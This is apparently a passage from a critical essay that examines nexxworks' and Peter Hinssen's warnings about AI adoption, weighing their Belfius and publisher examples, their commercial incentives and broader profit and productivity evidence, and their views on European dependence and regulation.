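The Ghent article begins, "If your company is still 'experimenting' with AI, you're already behind." The wording is nexxworks', not Hinssen's, though he said much the same about speed when he described waking up, checking his phone and wondering what had happened overnight.

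The article's example of a company that did not wait is the state-owned bank Belfius, which worked with the health insurer Alan to give employees of its corporate customers online consultations with doctors and psychologists, personal prevention plans and faster reimbursements. nexxworks calls this AI "actively solving a workforce problem" and cites a 43% rise in Belgian burnout cases between 2017 and 2022. That rise shows there is a problem, but the article has no figures on burnout, absence or costs among the people Belfius covers, so it doesn't show that AI is solving the problem.

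Hinssen's connection to Belfius also means it is not a neutral choice. Computable reported that he had joined the bank's board of directors and already sat on the board of Mediahuis, a closer tie than the advisory role his website describes. The event page for nexxworks' *AI Strategy Masterclass* mentions both seats, but the article that praises Belfius does not. A second example, "Mechelen Media House", may be a garbled reference to Mediahuis, whose name means "media house".

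That publisher is supposed to show the difference between tracking data and acting on it. Its AI chooses when to publish articles and which ones to put behind the paywall. It also flags subscribers who seem likely to cancel, which automatically starts a campaign to keep them. In the July masterclass, Hinssen said companies reach this point in three stages. They first see what is happening, then work out why, and finally use data to decide what to do next. Automatic decisions aren't necessarily better, though. The publisher could test this by leaving a random group of subscribers to the old method and comparing how many in each group cancel, but nexxworks reports no such comparison.

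Broader evidence gives little support to the warning. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published 17 months after the masterclass, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%, so most reported none. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not keep pace.

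Hinssen's side can reasonably reply that a company may need years of practice with AI before its profits show the effect. A flat average can also hide a few companies that are pulling ahead. And if AI is open heart surgery, companies that simply hand out chatbots should expect little, so the 37% might reflect how few have tried anything more ambitious.

The reply is a better argument for reorganising than for rushing, and De Ketelaere argued for reorganising at the same event. She split participants into sales staff, project managers and developers and had them design a product, represented by ducks. Sales could not accurately pass on what customers wanted, the project managers misread it, and the developers built the wrong product. Faster developers would only have made the same mistake sooner. That fits the coding study well, since writing code is only one step between an idea and a product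 people use.

De Ketelaere also advised companies to keep a small internal team that tests AI products, because firms that "at least experiment" with building AI understand what they are buying and negotiate better with suppliers. This advice conflicts with the article's warning that experimenting companies are behind. The warning is more defensible if it applies to companies that run trials for years and never act on the results.

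The company had a commercial reason to prefer the alarming version, because it was selling AI training and presented it as urgent. In October 2024, nexxworks ran *The (next) Era of AI*, a three-day tour of Munich moderated by Hinssen and De Ketelaere. Places cost €7,490 each and sold out. Thirty participants at full price would have brought in about €225,000 before the cost of hotels, meals and visits. The Ghent masterclass had 100 places. A Dubai edition of nexxworks' *AI Strategy Masterclass* offered 40 places at 6,500 dirhams, or about $1,770, each.

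In the Munich advertisement, nexxworks also made a rare forecast with a deadline. It wrote that the "mass hysteria about AI" would be gone within a year, while business applications would be thriving. The advertisement values the chip maker Nvidia at $1.8 trillion, which dates it to early 2024. The hysteria had not gone by July 2025, when the company's account of Hinssen's masterclass described Meta offering AI researchers signing bonuses of $100 million and start-ups launching at billion-dollar valuations. "Thriving" is too vague to check, though McKinsey's 37% suggests that many applications were not yet earning much.

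### Power, Europe and regulation

At the July 2025 masterclass, Hinssen spent much of his time discussing who controls AI. He described alliances that shifted from week to week, as OpenAI moved away from Microsoft, Meta invested in the data company Scale AI, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman teamed up with Apple's former chief designer Jony Ive. He called this "chess on steroids". He also said that Silicon Valley now openly embraced nationalism and military work, and named Palantir and Anduril as leaders in AI-driven weapons.

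He worries that governments no longer restrain such companies. China reasserted control over Tencent and Alibaba, he said, whereas in the West such checks are disappearing. Yet nexxworks reports that in the same talk he said Apple might lose $20 billion a year because of antitrust rulings. Courts that can cost Apple that much are a substantial check. He may have meant that courts act too slowly or that governments lack the will to use other powers, but nexxworks doesn't report that. It also doesn't report whether he would want anything like China's methods in Europe.

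He was gloomy about Europe. The continent once had Nokia, Ericsson and the Ghent social network Netlog, but now it "risks irrelevance", in nexxworks' words, because much of its best talent has left for the United States. In his 2018 interview with Computable, he had blamed small, divided markets and a shortage of money. By 2025 he saw one opportunity for Europe, because stricter American immigration rules might send talented people there instead.

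His most vivid example of dependence is fighter jets. According to nexxworks, "we" lease them, and software on American servers determines what they can do. Belgium bought its F-35s, so the claim about leasing is wrong if "we" means Belgium, but an owner can still depend on the maker for software and spare parts. Companies can be dependent in a similar way. The private version of ChatGPT that impressed Hinssen in 2023 was meant to keep a firm's documents from leaking, but the firm still relied on an American supplier for the model. De Ketelaere's small internal team would at least help a company judge how hard it would be to switch suppliers.

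Hinssen says less about regulation. In the ISF podcast he argues that technology companies advance faster than any framework can handle, so businesses can't rely on compliance alone. That advice on managing risk is compatible with wanting either stricter or looser rules. The AI masterclass covered legal and ethical risks, and nexxworks says De Ketelaere helped to draft the AI Act, the EU's law regulating AI. Hinssen doesn't say in any of these talks and posts whether he thinks the Act is too strict or too weak.

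His column in De Tijd of 12 October 2026, listed in Drimble's *Liever een raket dan een brandend bushokje* (2026) ("Better a rocket than a burning bus shelter"), also deals with control over technology. According to the summary, not every child has to become a programmer, but every child should experience technology as something people can make themselves and not only as something that happens to them. The summary doesn't mention AI, but the idea is close to De Ketelaere's advice that a company should build enough to know what it is buying.
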